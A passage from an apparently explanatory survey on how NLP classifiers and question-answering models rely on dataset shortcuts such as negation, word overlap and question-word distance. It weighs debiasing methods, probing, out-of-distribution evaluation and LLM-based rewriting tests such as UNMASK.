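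If the problem is that training includes too few examples of rare combinations, adding more should help. He reports that MNLI has only 727 high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, and that accuracy on HANS kept rising during training after accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs had levelled off. In a related experiment on paraphrases, deleting the training examples that went against the overlap pattern lowered accuracy on a challenge set by 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 points when random examples were deleted.

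Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, found that BERT-type models exceeded 99% accuracy on several test subsets when trained directly on NLI datasets built around negation. The test data came from the same sources as the training data, so the models may have learned patterns specific to those datasets, but they can still handle the combinations.

New examples can also strengthen a shortcut. When people edited SNLI sentences to change the correct label, the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word rose from 52% to 66%, according to He. The editors evidently tended to use negation to create contradictions, as the original crowd workers had.

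### Erasing the feature

The second experiment erased a feature from RoBERTa-large's internal representation of the sentence pair. The method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a simple classifier to detect the feature from the representation, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until no such classifier can detect it.

Overlap was largely erased after about 300 rounds. At the same point, accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments, while average accuracy fell less. Erasing "!!" did little harm to accuracy. When negation was erased, accuracy held up better than it had with overlap, then fell suddenly.

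A representation in this model has 1,024 numbers, so 300 rounds could plausibly remove a lot besides overlap. The "!!" result serves as a control, because a similar number of rounds left accuracy almost intact. This supports the view that overlap is hard to separate from information the model needs. For instance, to detect whether a hypothesis rearranges its premise, a model has to detect that they share words.

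*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) reports mixed results with the same erasure method on other tasks. In film reviews with a rating such as "8/10", erasing the rating cut BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 58.8%. In online comments, erasing the word "kill" cut a toxicity classifier's accuracy only from 79.4% to 78.6%. Toxic comments usually contain other signs of toxicity, so the classifier may have relied less on "kill".

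### Features that stay readable after debiasing

Other debiasing methods leave the representation free to keep the feature. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that these methods often make it easier to read out. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect overlap or negation from the representation, and measured

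compression = bits needed without the representation / bits needed with it

Suppose the probe classifies 1,000 pairs as high or low overlap, and half of them are high. Without the representation, encoding the labels takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits in total. If the representation reduces the total to 286 bits, the compression is about 3.5. The total includes the bits added by the probe's mistakes while it learns, so a feature that takes many examples to find gets a lower score than an obvious one.

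In BERT models trained on MNLI, word overlap was easier to read out from the representations of all eight debiased models than from those of the ordinarily trained model, with compression between 3.6 and 4.9 compared with 3.2. All eight were still more accurate on the HANS overlap cases that are not entailments, scoring between 53.2% and 75.3% compared with 38.9%. On SNLI, however, overlap was harder to read out from two of the seven debiased models.

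Mendelson and Belinkov also compared models with each other. In six of seven combinations of feature and dataset, the models that improved most on challenge examples tended to have the most readable shortcut features. The exception was negation on MNLI. Each comparison used only six to eight models, so the individual correlations are uncertain.

Joshi and colleagues' third experiment offers an explanation. A model that has learned what "not good" means must keep some trace of "not" that a probe can find, whereas an irrelevant feature leaves no such trace once it stops predicting the label. They first tested this on artificial sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched. In the other, the symbol 2 reversed the answer whenever it was present. As they weakened the correlation between 2 and the label, 2 became harder to detect with a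 probe in the first task but stayed easy to detect in the second.

They then measured compression for RoBERTa-large on MNLI, using four debiasing methods. Subsampling drops examples until the data are balanced. Product of experts is described earlier. Debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that a shortcut-only model gets right, and Group DRO trains the model to improve on the group where it performs worst.

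| Training method | Negation | Overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

Negation and overlap remained as easy to read out after debiasing as before, or became easier, as the explanation predicts. Joshi and colleagues say that debiasing makes the "!!" feature harder to read out, but the figure for debiased focal loss, 48.5, is slightly higher than the starting point. Product of experts lowered the figure only a little. Subsampling and Group DRO lowered it much more, and both use labels showing which examples contain the feature. Debiased focal loss and product of experts depend instead on how well a second model captures the shortcut.

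The explanation also accounts better for a feature staying readable than for it becoming more readable. Subsampling, the only method here that balances the data directly, barely changed how readable overlap was. Debiasing also does not always make features more readable. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that its method, DCT, made shortcut features less readable, while the other methods it tested made several of them more readable.

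Even after subsampling, "!!" has much higher compression than word overlap, presumably because two exclamation marks are easier to spot than shared words. Compression is therefore useful for comparing one feature before and after training, but not for comparing different features. It also can't show whether a model relies on a feature, because the representation may contain information that the model doesn't use in its final prediction.

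### Is every link between a word and a label spurious?

Gardner and colleagues call the link between "not" and contradiction spurious, even though a good model has to use the word, because they think that meaning lies in combinations of words. Reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, but the word can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark. A classifier that relies on "amazing" alone depends on how often reviewers use it in each way, which could change with the next set of reviews. Gardner and colleagues conclude that a dataset meant to test understanding should make every label equally likely given any single word.

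They also show why real datasets fail this standard. Take a task with two labels where "amazing" should be evenly split between them. Suppose that whenever a writer produces a negative example with "amazing", they discard it with probability r and start again. Among the finished examples with "amazing", the positive share is then

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, two thirds are positive. Collecting more data from the same writers won't correct the imbalance, and only makes it easier to detect. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found significant imbalances for very many words, including "for" and "to", which are both associated with the neutral label.

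Models learn these weaker patterns too. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input, placing it once in the premise and once in the hypothesis. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a higher probability for the first group, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. This is a sufficiency test with nearly all of the usual input removed, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that such strange inputs may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

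Jacob Eisenstein, in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a word's correlation with a label differs from its effect on the label. His examples come from restaurant reviews. If reviewers usually praise pizza and complain about sushi, "pizza" predicts praise, but replacing it with "sushi" in a given review doesn't change the sentiment. If "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common, no single word in these phrases predicts the sentiment, but changing any one of them reverses it.

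Such perfect balance almost never occurs in real text, so nearly every word will predict some label. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the correlations that matter requires knowledge of the task. He would concentrate on words like "pizza", which predict the label but don't affect it. He also argues that singling out negation is hard to justify, because "wasn't" can't be told apart from "delicious" by its correlation with the label or its effect on it. In NLI, at least, there is another reason to single it out, since the task requires reading the premise.

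Joshi and colleagues add that if a word really does affect the label, its effects need not cancel out across contexts. An even split may therefore be the wrong target. They are less fair in saying that Gardner and colleagues think a model shouldn't rely on a single feature in any way. Gardner and colleagues want the label to depend on interactions between words, and a model that uses "not" together with the premise meets both groups' requirements. The two groups disagree about whether developers should try to remove every correlation between a single word and the label.

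In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the word pairs and then misread "not very good". If the pairs were balanced too, the model would have nothing to learn from. They also argue that a default reading is useful when the context is incomplete, since people rely on such defaults all the time.

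Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, reweighted SNLI's training examples to even out the labels for 3,866 words at once. Before reweighting, "nobody" appeared in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. The reweighting lowered the average imbalance from 0.057 to 0.040, but for a sample of two-word phrases the imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122. RoBERTa-large models trained on the reweighted data were still more accurate when an example had the usual label for its words than when it had an unusual one.

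Serrano and colleagues treat this difference in accuracy as a sign of bias, but Joshi and colleagues' results suggest another cause. Examples that combine a word like "not" with an unusual label may be harder, so even a model without the shortcut might do worse on them. The reported p-values show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its size. The finding that two-word phrases were not balanced is stronger because it comes from the data alone.

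### How sufficient each kind of feature should be

A good model should respond to a feature as the correct label does. The table applies this to three kinds of feature.

| Feature and prediction | If someone removes it | If someone adds it to an example with another label |
|---|---|---|
| "!!" and neutral | The prediction never changes | The prediction never changes |
| "Not" and contradiction | The prediction usually changes | The prediction changes about half the time |
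| "The movie is brilliant" and positive | It depends on the rest of the review | The prediction usually changes |

The expected score of one half for "not" is the rough estimate from earlier, and it applies when the word negates the whole hypothesis. A score of 0 would be as bad as a score of 1, because a model that never switched to contradiction would be ignoring the word. A researcher also has to check which pairs switched. They should be almost entirely pairs that were entailments, and a model that switched on the neutral pairs instead would get the same score while being wrong every time. High word overlap has no comparable expected score because the correct label depends on how the words are rearranged, so a researcher has to compare predictions with correct labels.

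When a test keeps the feature and draws new contexts, the model should predict the label as often as it is correct, and for the right examples. Adding "!!" should therefore leave the mix of predictions unchanged. Researchers have not agreed on what a model should predict when it sees only "not". Gardner and colleagues' standard implies a third for each label, but a model trained on fragments would learn the share of contradictions in its data. In Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI figures, that share was 53% for negation words in the hypothesis. A score on the bare word can show that two models differ, but not that either has the right amount of sufficiency.

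Bansal and Sharma turned the principle into a training method. They estimate how much a feature really affects the label, then add training examples with the feature switched on or off and labels that match the estimate. A variant treats the effect as zero. On the film reviews with ratings, matching the estimated effect gave an average accuracy of 63.4% across four groups defined by rating and sentiment, compared with 68.0% for the zero-effect variant and 56.3% for ordinary training. Overall accuracy was about 89% for all three. On the online comments, matching the estimate was slightly better, at 66.3% against 65.9%. Their results don't show that matching the true effect works better than aiming for zero, even when the feature is informative.

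The estimate also depends on annotators' labels, which may be wrong. In the comments, the word "gay" raised the estimated probability of a toxic label by 22 points, while "racist" raised it by only 15. A model that matched those figures would reproduce the annotators' bias. The name of a group should have no effect on a toxicity label, even if the training labels show one.

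## Debiased question-answering models that still use the shortcut

Researchers often judge a debiasing method by testing the resulting model on other datasets for the same task. If accuracy rises, they tend to conclude that the model relies less on the shortcut. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) tested this conclusion for question answering by also measuring how much models relied on particular shortcuts. One method raised accuracy on other datasets but barely changed reliance, and another reduced measured reliance while accuracy on other datasets fell.

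Their main dataset was SQuAD, in which the answer to each question appears word for word in a Wikipedia passage. A model can often find the answer without understanding the question, for instance by choosing a name that appears in the passage near a word from the question.

### Splitting the questions by whether the shortcut works

A model can correctly answer "Where was Ada Lovelace born?" by choosing a place near the question's words if the passage reads "Ada Lovelace was born in London". This rule helps less if the passage reads "Ada Lovelace, only legitimate child of Lord Byron and his wife Annabella, came into this world in London", where 15 words separate "Lovelace" from "London".

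Mikula and colleagues measured reliance on this feature in four steps:

1. For each of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's validation set, a program counts the words between the answer and the nearest question word in the passage.
2. The researchers try different thresholds for dividing the questions into "near" and "far" groups, and keep the one that gives BERT-base the largest gap in accuracy. Each group normally needs at least 1,600 questions. The best threshold was 7 words, which left 1,651 questions in the far group.
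3. They draw 800 questions at random from each group and record the model's exact-match accuracy, the share of answers identical to a correct one. They do this 100 times.
4. For each group, they take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results, and calculate

gap = max(0, bottom of the better group's range − top of the worse group's range)

They call this gap "prediction bias". If a model's range is 82% to 87% on near questions and 67% to 73% on far ones, the gap is 82 − 73 = 9 points, although the midpoints of the ranges are 14.5 points apart.

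The formula is deliberately cautious. With 800 questions and accuracy around 80%, each range is about 5.5 points wide, so the formula subtracts roughly that much from the ordinary difference. A real difference of several points can therefore be reported as a gap of 0. The ranges account for variation in which test questions were sampled but not for variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each model once.

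Far questions might be harder, so the researchers also calculated a gap for people. Three people had answered each validation question. The researchers scored their answers against one another and reported the smallest gap. Reporting the smallest gap may understate how much harder one group of questions is.

The table lists all seven features, two of which were new, with gaps in percentage points.

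| Feature | What the program measures | Gap, BERT-base | Gap, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Words in the correct answer | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Question-word distance | Words between the answer and the nearest question word | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Keyword similarity | Similarity of question and answer, with more weight on rare words | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Matching names (new) | Names in the passage of the type the question asks for, such as people for "who" | 2.5 | 0.7 |
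| Shared words | Words that appear in both question and passage | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Subject position (new) | Whether the answer comes before or after the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer position | Which sentence contains the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Question-word distance is the clearest shortcut, because BERT has a large gap and people have almost none. BERT's largest gap is for answer length, but this is poor evidence of a shortcut because people have an even larger gap, probably because they find it hard to agree on exactly where a long answer starts and ends. Answer position showed no gap and was not included in the debiasing experiments.

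### Ordinary models behave as expected

The researchers fine-tuned five models on SQuAD and tested them on three other datasets. AdversarialQA has questions that people wrote to fool a model, NaturalQuestions has real search queries, and TriviaQA has trivia questions. They scored the models by F1, which in question answering measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

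| Model | Gap for question-word distance | Average F1 on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 8.6 | 47.9 |
| Electra-base | 8.0 | 52.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6.6 | 53.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 4.8 | 58.3 |
| T5-large | 4.7 | 61.3 |

Models with smaller gaps were, without exception, more accurate on other datasets. If debiased models followed the same pattern, accuracy on other datasets would be a reasonable substitute for measuring reliance on the shortcut.

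Two instruction-tuned models gave mixed results. Flan-T5-large had an average gap of 2.3 over the seven features, close to the 2.2 for people, but it had been trained on SQuAD. T0, which had not been trained on SQuAD, had an average gap of 5.1, higher than BERT's 4.0.

### Three debiasing methods

Mikula and colleagues then debiased BERT-base in three ways, targeting one of the six remaining features at a time:

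- Resampling repeats training questions from the smaller group until both groups are the same size.
- LearnedMixin is a form of product of experts that learns how much weight to give the limited model on each example.
- Confidence regularization trains the model to copy an ordinary model's predictions, but with less confidence on questions that a limited model finds easy.

For LearnedMixin and confidence regularization, the limited model was trained only on questions where the shortcut works. The table shows averages over the six target features. "Harder group" is exact-match accuracy on whichever group of questions the model handles worse, and the last three columns show the change in F1 from the original model.

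| Method | Gap | Harder group | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 75.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4% | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | 71.6% | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 76.1% | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 |

Ranking the methods by smallest gap gives the opposite order from ranking them by highest accuracy elsewhere. LearnedMixin has the smallest gap but the worst accuracy elsewhere, while confidence regularization has the best accuracy elsewhere but almost the same gap as the original model.

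For question-word distance, confidence regularization raised average F1 on the other datasets by 2.8 points, but the gap grew from 8.6 to 9.7 points. The researchers present this as a case where a debiasing method increased reliance on the shortcut, but each model was trained only once, so the 1.1-point change could be chance. The safer conclusion is that reliance did not clearly fall, so the improvement on other datasets need not come from reduced reliance on the shortcut.

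LearnedMixin's lead in reducing the gap is also doubtful, because most of it comes from answer length. For that feature, it cut the gap from 12.5 to 0.9, far below the 13.6 for people. Accuracy on questions with long answers rose by only 1.4 points, so nearly all of the reduction came from doing worse on questions with short answers. Mikula and colleagues warn that a model can shrink its gap by getting worse at easy questions and that reductions below the human level mean little. Without answer length, the average gap is 2.1 for resampling, 2.6 for LearnedMixin, 3.1 for the original model and 3.3 for confidence regularization. Resampling, the simplest method, was the only one that reduced the gap for every feature.

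Ranking by accuracy on the harder group changes the order again, with confidence regularization first, followed by the original model, resampling and LearnedMixin. Accuracy on other datasets gives the same order. A model that improves on both groups, but more on the easy one, has a larger gap and makes fewer errors where the shortcut fails. The gap is the better measure of reliance, because a generally more capable model will do better on both groups. But a developer who mainly wants fewer errors on the harder questions might reasonably choose confidence regularization.

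Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can also increase its reliance on another. When LearnedMixin targeted keyword similarity, it eliminated the gap for that shortcut but increased the gap for question-word distance by 2.2 points. Both LearnedMixin and confidence regularization were sensitive to their settings, which the researchers chose using question-word distance. They also tuned LearnedMixin for accuracy on AdversarialQA, so it was not a fully independent test of that method.

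### Do the datasets share shortcuts?

Mikula and colleagues suggest that the other datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD. A model that relies on these shortcuts could then do well on all the datasets, and its accuracy on a new one would not reveal that reliance. To test this, they trained RoBERTa-large on each of the four datasets and measured each trained model's gaps on the same SQuAD validation questions.

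| Training dataset | Question-word distance | Keyword similarity | Matching names | Average of all seven features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| People, for comparison | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

For each of these three features, at least one model trained on another dataset had a larger gap than people did, and usually a much larger one. The high average for TriviaQA comes mostly from a gap of 43.2 for answer length, perhaps because TriviaQA's answers tend to be short. Training on AdversarialQA reduced all three gaps, which suggests that training on questions written to fool a model can reduce reliance on known shortcuts.

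These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because every gap in the table comes from SQuAD questions. Questions whose answers are far from the question's words may be harder for a model trained on any dataset, even if people find them no harder. A more direct test would be to split NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA by the same features and check how often the shortcut gives the right answer there.

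Shared shortcuts would explain why relying on them does no harm on another dataset, but not why confidence regularization gained 5.9 points on NaturalQuestions when its average gap hardly changed. The method may have helped for a reason unrelated to the targeted features, such as making the model less overconfident in general.

### Compared with a phrase-sufficiency test

Comparing groups of questions uses only natural text, so there is no need to choose replacements for hidden words, and a wrapper that detects masks could not change the result. The comparison also works for features such as answer length, which no set of input words represents. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* uses a similar division and notes that models can match people on questions where a shortcut works, yet do worse where it fails.

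The main weakness is that the two groups contain different questions. Far questions may have longer sentences or rarer words, and the human baseline corrects only for differences that also affect people. A sufficiency test compares two versions of the same input, so the question's difficulty matters much less.

The gap is also closer to a measure of necessity than of sufficiency. It shows that a model does worse when the helpful feature is missing, but not that the feature alone produces its answers. The model's wrong answers could provide some evidence of sufficiency. If a model relies on distance, its errors on far questions should usually be words close to a question word. A researcher could count how often this happens and compare the rate with the rate among people's errors, without masking anything.

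Planting a shortcut of known strength in SQuAD's training questions could test whether the gap correctly ranks the debiased models by their reliance on it. Mohammad and Younis planted colour shortcuts in ship photographs and tested five debiasing methods. The rate at which recolouring the hull changed correct predictions had a correlation of −0.97 with worst-group accuracy.

### A masking test for question-word distance

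A masking test could complement the gap for question-word distance. It would keep the whole passage and mask every question word except the one nearest the answer in the passage. With the passage "Ada Lovelace was born in London", the model would receive only "born" as its question. If it still answered "London", then "born" would be sufficient for the answer, given the passage.

The test needs two controls. One masks the entire question, because a model may guess the answer from the passage alone. The other keeps a question word that appears in the passage but farther from the answer. A model that relies on distance should then give its original answer less often and instead choose something near that word.

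A fair comparison would test the original and debiased models on the same questions, using only those that every model answers correctly when given the full question. A high score for one model would mean little, since choosing something near "born" is a sensible guess when the rest of the question is missing, but differences between models would be more informative. If LearnedMixin reduced the gap for some feature but the nearby word remained just as sufficient, the smaller gap might only reflect worse performance on easy questions. None of the three methods trains on masked text, so the comparison would avoid the problem that DBR raises. The models could still differ in how they handle masks, so it is better to use the test alongside the gap than in place of it.

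### Ranking models by accuracy on other datasets

Later work suggests that the choice of dataset matters a great deal. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked ten models trained on SQuAD by their accuracy on different datasets and by their average reliance on five shortcuts. They measured reliance using the same division of SQuAD questions, but expressed the gap as a percentage of accuracy. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

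The table shows how well accuracy on each dataset matched the ranking by reliance. The last column gives the average reliance of a RoBERTa-large model trained on that dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by reliance (τ) | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
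| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Most of the gain from confidence regularization in *Think Twice* was in NaturalQuestions accuracy, which barely predicted reliance. T5-large had the best NaturalQuestions score, but its average reliance was 4.65%, higher than ELECTRA-large's 3.61%.

The TriviaQA figures also count against the simplest version of the shared-shortcut explanation. Training on TriviaQA produced one of the two models that rely most on shortcuts, yet accuracy on TriviaQA matched the ranking of models by reliance better than accuracy on any other dataset did. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions give poor rankings because their passages have unusual formats, so the scores partly measure how well a model handles the format.

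These were ten ordinary models, not debiased versions of one model. Some of the agreement probably reflects general ability, since accuracy on SQuAD itself gave a τ of 0.70. Debiased versions of the same model differ less in ability, so accuracy on other datasets could be a worse guide to how much they rely on the shortcut than the table suggests.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to 32 billion parameters on small samples of SNLI or MNLI and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other datasets, including HANS. To control for performance on the training task, they subtracted the accuracy it predicted on each dataset, then checked whether the remainders rose and fell together. They found no consistent pattern. The remainders for two datasets could move together for one model but not for another, much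 as results on HANS and the high-overlap MNLI pairs suggested different conclusions about RoBERTa-large. One model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where chance was 50%.

Benchmarks that use worst-group accuracy, most of them image benchmarks, provide more direct evidence about debiasing methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results for 22 methods in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. Retraining the last layer was the best method on Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird, but the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They argue that a valid benchmark should agree most with others in which the shortcut makes the task harder by a similar amount. MNLI failed this test, so a method's rank on MNLI may be a poor guide to its rank on other tasks.

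Some datasets may be unable to reveal a shortcut. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks for unfamiliar data don't change the shortcut in a way that would hurt a model relying on it. Even when a dataset contains examples that would hurt such a model, the average score can hide them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual pattern, in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, can result from averaging over very different examples.

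## Rewriting shortcuts out of the text to compare debiasing methods

Accuracy on other datasets does not reliably show how much a model relies on a shortcut. A more direct test is to remove the shortcut from the text and check whether the prediction changes. Masking is a crude way to do this, but a language model can rewrite the whole sentence without the shortcut while keeping its meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK, a system that uses such rewrites to find shortcuts, test whether models depend on them and compare methods of reducing that dependence.

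### From examples to rules

The search by Haraguchi and colleagues could find only patterns made of particular words. UNMASK describes each pattern as a line of computer code that returns true or false for any input, so a pattern can also involve counting shared words or comparing lengths. For MNLI, the search went as follows:

1. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposed 625 patterns.
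2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each line of code matched its description, and GPT-4o corrected the faulty ones. After the researchers dropped bad code and merged near-duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
3. A statistical test kept the patterns that were linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. The researchers took the ten with the best combined score for the strength of the link, how common the pattern was and how often it predicted the label correctly.

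So far this concerns only the dataset. Two further tests ask whether a trained model uses the patterns.

### A screen for sufficiency and a rewrite for necessity

The first test, a screen, looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. It compares two rates:

r(present) = share of examples given the linked label, among those with the pattern whose correct label is different

r(absent) = the corresponding share among examples without the pattern

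Suppose 1,000 sentence pairs contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and the model calls 80 of them contradictions, an error rate of 8%. Suppose it makes the same mistake on 4% of pairs without a negation word. A pattern passes if the error rate is higher when the pattern is present and the difference is statistically significant at the 1% level.

The screen gives evidence about sufficiency because it shows whether the model follows the pattern even when the context supports another label. It also uses real text and correct labels, which avoids most of the problems with masks.

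All ten MNLI patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava do not report the rates for any pattern, though, and passing is weak evidence of their size. With 10,000 pairs that have a pattern and 200,000 that don't, rates of 2.5% and 2.0% would be different enough to pass. The screen also runs on the training data, where a model has already seen the right answers and may have memorised some exceptions.

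In the second test, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the label correct. A program checks that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The researchers then calculate

shift = p(rewritten) − p(original)

where p is the model's probability for the linked label. If the probability of entailment falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the shift is −15 points. A pattern counts as "causally exploited" if the average shift is below −3 points and significant at the 1% level.

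Rewriting a pattern out of the text tests whether the pattern is necessary, because it removes the pattern and keeps the rest. In online comments, removing interjections alone did not reliably lower BERT's probability of "toxic" (p = 0.068). Ravuru and Srivastava describe interjections as "not individually sufficient", but the result suggests that they are not individually necessary. Interjections might still be enough to make BERT call a harmless comment toxic, and only a test like the screen could show that.

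The screen uses examples where the linked label is wrong, whereas the MNLI rewrites start from examples where it is right. A negative shift on MNLI therefore means the model became less sure of a correct answer.

### What the rewrites confirmed

The table lists the ten MNLI patterns and the average shift for each, in percentage points, over three training seeds. The paper doesn't name the model for these shifts, but they are evidently BERT's, since RoBERTa's shifts were under 3 points for the patterns that only BERT exploited. "Rewrites" is the number of original pairs used in each test.

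| Pattern | Linked label | Shift | Rewrites | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
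| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative in only one | Contradiction | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
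| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The rewrites confirmed nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and the same patterns were confirmed for all three seeds. The nine patterns represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, since three are versions of word overlap and most of the others involve negation. The system therefore mainly recovered what researchers already knew about MNLI, which is reassuring because the method starts without a list of candidate shortcuts.

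The rejected pattern had a larger shift than two of the confirmed ones. It failed the test because only 27 pairs were available, which by the paper's calculation gave a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Ravuru and Srivastava read the result as a sign that neither model uses the pattern, but it is better described as inconclusive.

They also call RoBERTa "immune" to the three patterns confirmed only on BERT. That claim is too strong for tests with 47 to 78 pairs. Every pair that fits the first of these patterns also has a negation word in the hypothesis, a broader pattern that RoBERTa did respond to. RoBERTa may react more to "not" than to "no", or the smaller sample may have missed an effect.

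### What else a rewrite changes

A shift is evidence of a shortcut only if the correct label stays the same. To check this, a human reviewer read 100 accepted rewrites, five for each pattern on MNLI and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The label was still correct in 94 of them, and the pattern had disappeared in 98.

On MNLI alone, 45 of 50 rewrites passed, and the five failures matter because the shifts are small. Suppose a model classifies every pair correctly, and a tenth of the rewrites turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. If its probability of contradiction falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on those pairs and stays the same on the rest, the average shift is −8 points, about the same as for negation words. The failures' real effect is probably smaller, because all five were borderline cases, such as softening "never" to "rarely". But with five rewrites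 checked per pattern, the audit can't show which patterns the errors affect most.

Rewriting can also make a pair harder without changing its label. To remove the first pattern in the table, GPT-4o has to rewrite the pair so that the two sentences share at most two words, counting words like "the". An entailment pair then tests whether a model can recognize a paraphrase. Joshi and colleagues argued that pairs with little overlap can require knowledge that pairs with high overlap don't. BERT's loss of 15 points may partly reflect gaps in that knowledge.

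Sometimes the rewrite removes too little of the shortcut. In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis says that temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form because "no one knows this construction style". The rewritten version says that they "cannot" do so because the style "is unknown". GPT-4o was instructed not to substitute synonyms, but the program accepted the change because its list of negation words contains "can't" and not "cannot". A model that responds to negation in general would probably keep its prediction, so the shift would understate its reliance on negation.

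The same rewrite removed four patterns at once, including two uses of "all" in the premise. This was the normal procedure, and the change in probability counted towards each of the four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the change is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. But the limit holds only if the rewrite removes the pattern completely and the patterns don't cancel each other out.

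In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) offer a partial remedy for unwanted changes. They studied reward models, which score a language model's responses by how good people would find them. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with one. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as though the reward model penalized opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore correctly showed that the opening vowel had no effect.

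For UNMASK, this would mean asking GPT-4o to put the pattern back and comparing the two rewritten versions. General changes in fluency would then largely cancel out. But Reber and colleagues assume that unwanted changes are equally likely when removing a pattern and when restoring it. Removing word overlap requires a paraphrase and restoring it doesn't, so the extra difficulty would remain.

### Why sentiment words score nearly zero

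As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the system on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB. It found ten patterns in each, all lists of evaluative words or phrases such as "superb" or "not enough". Only five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test. The rewrites confirmed none of these, with average shifts of −0.26 and −0.67 points. These results come from BERT with a single seed.

The paper presents this as the correct outcome, because sentiment words are what the task is about. It's better than flagging "superb" as a shortcut, but the test was almost guaranteed to produce this result. To remove "superb" from a favourable review and keep the review favourable, GPT-4o has to leave or add other praise, such as "masterly". Unlike masking, the rewrite removes the word but keeps its meaning, so any model that knows both words will give the same answer before and after.

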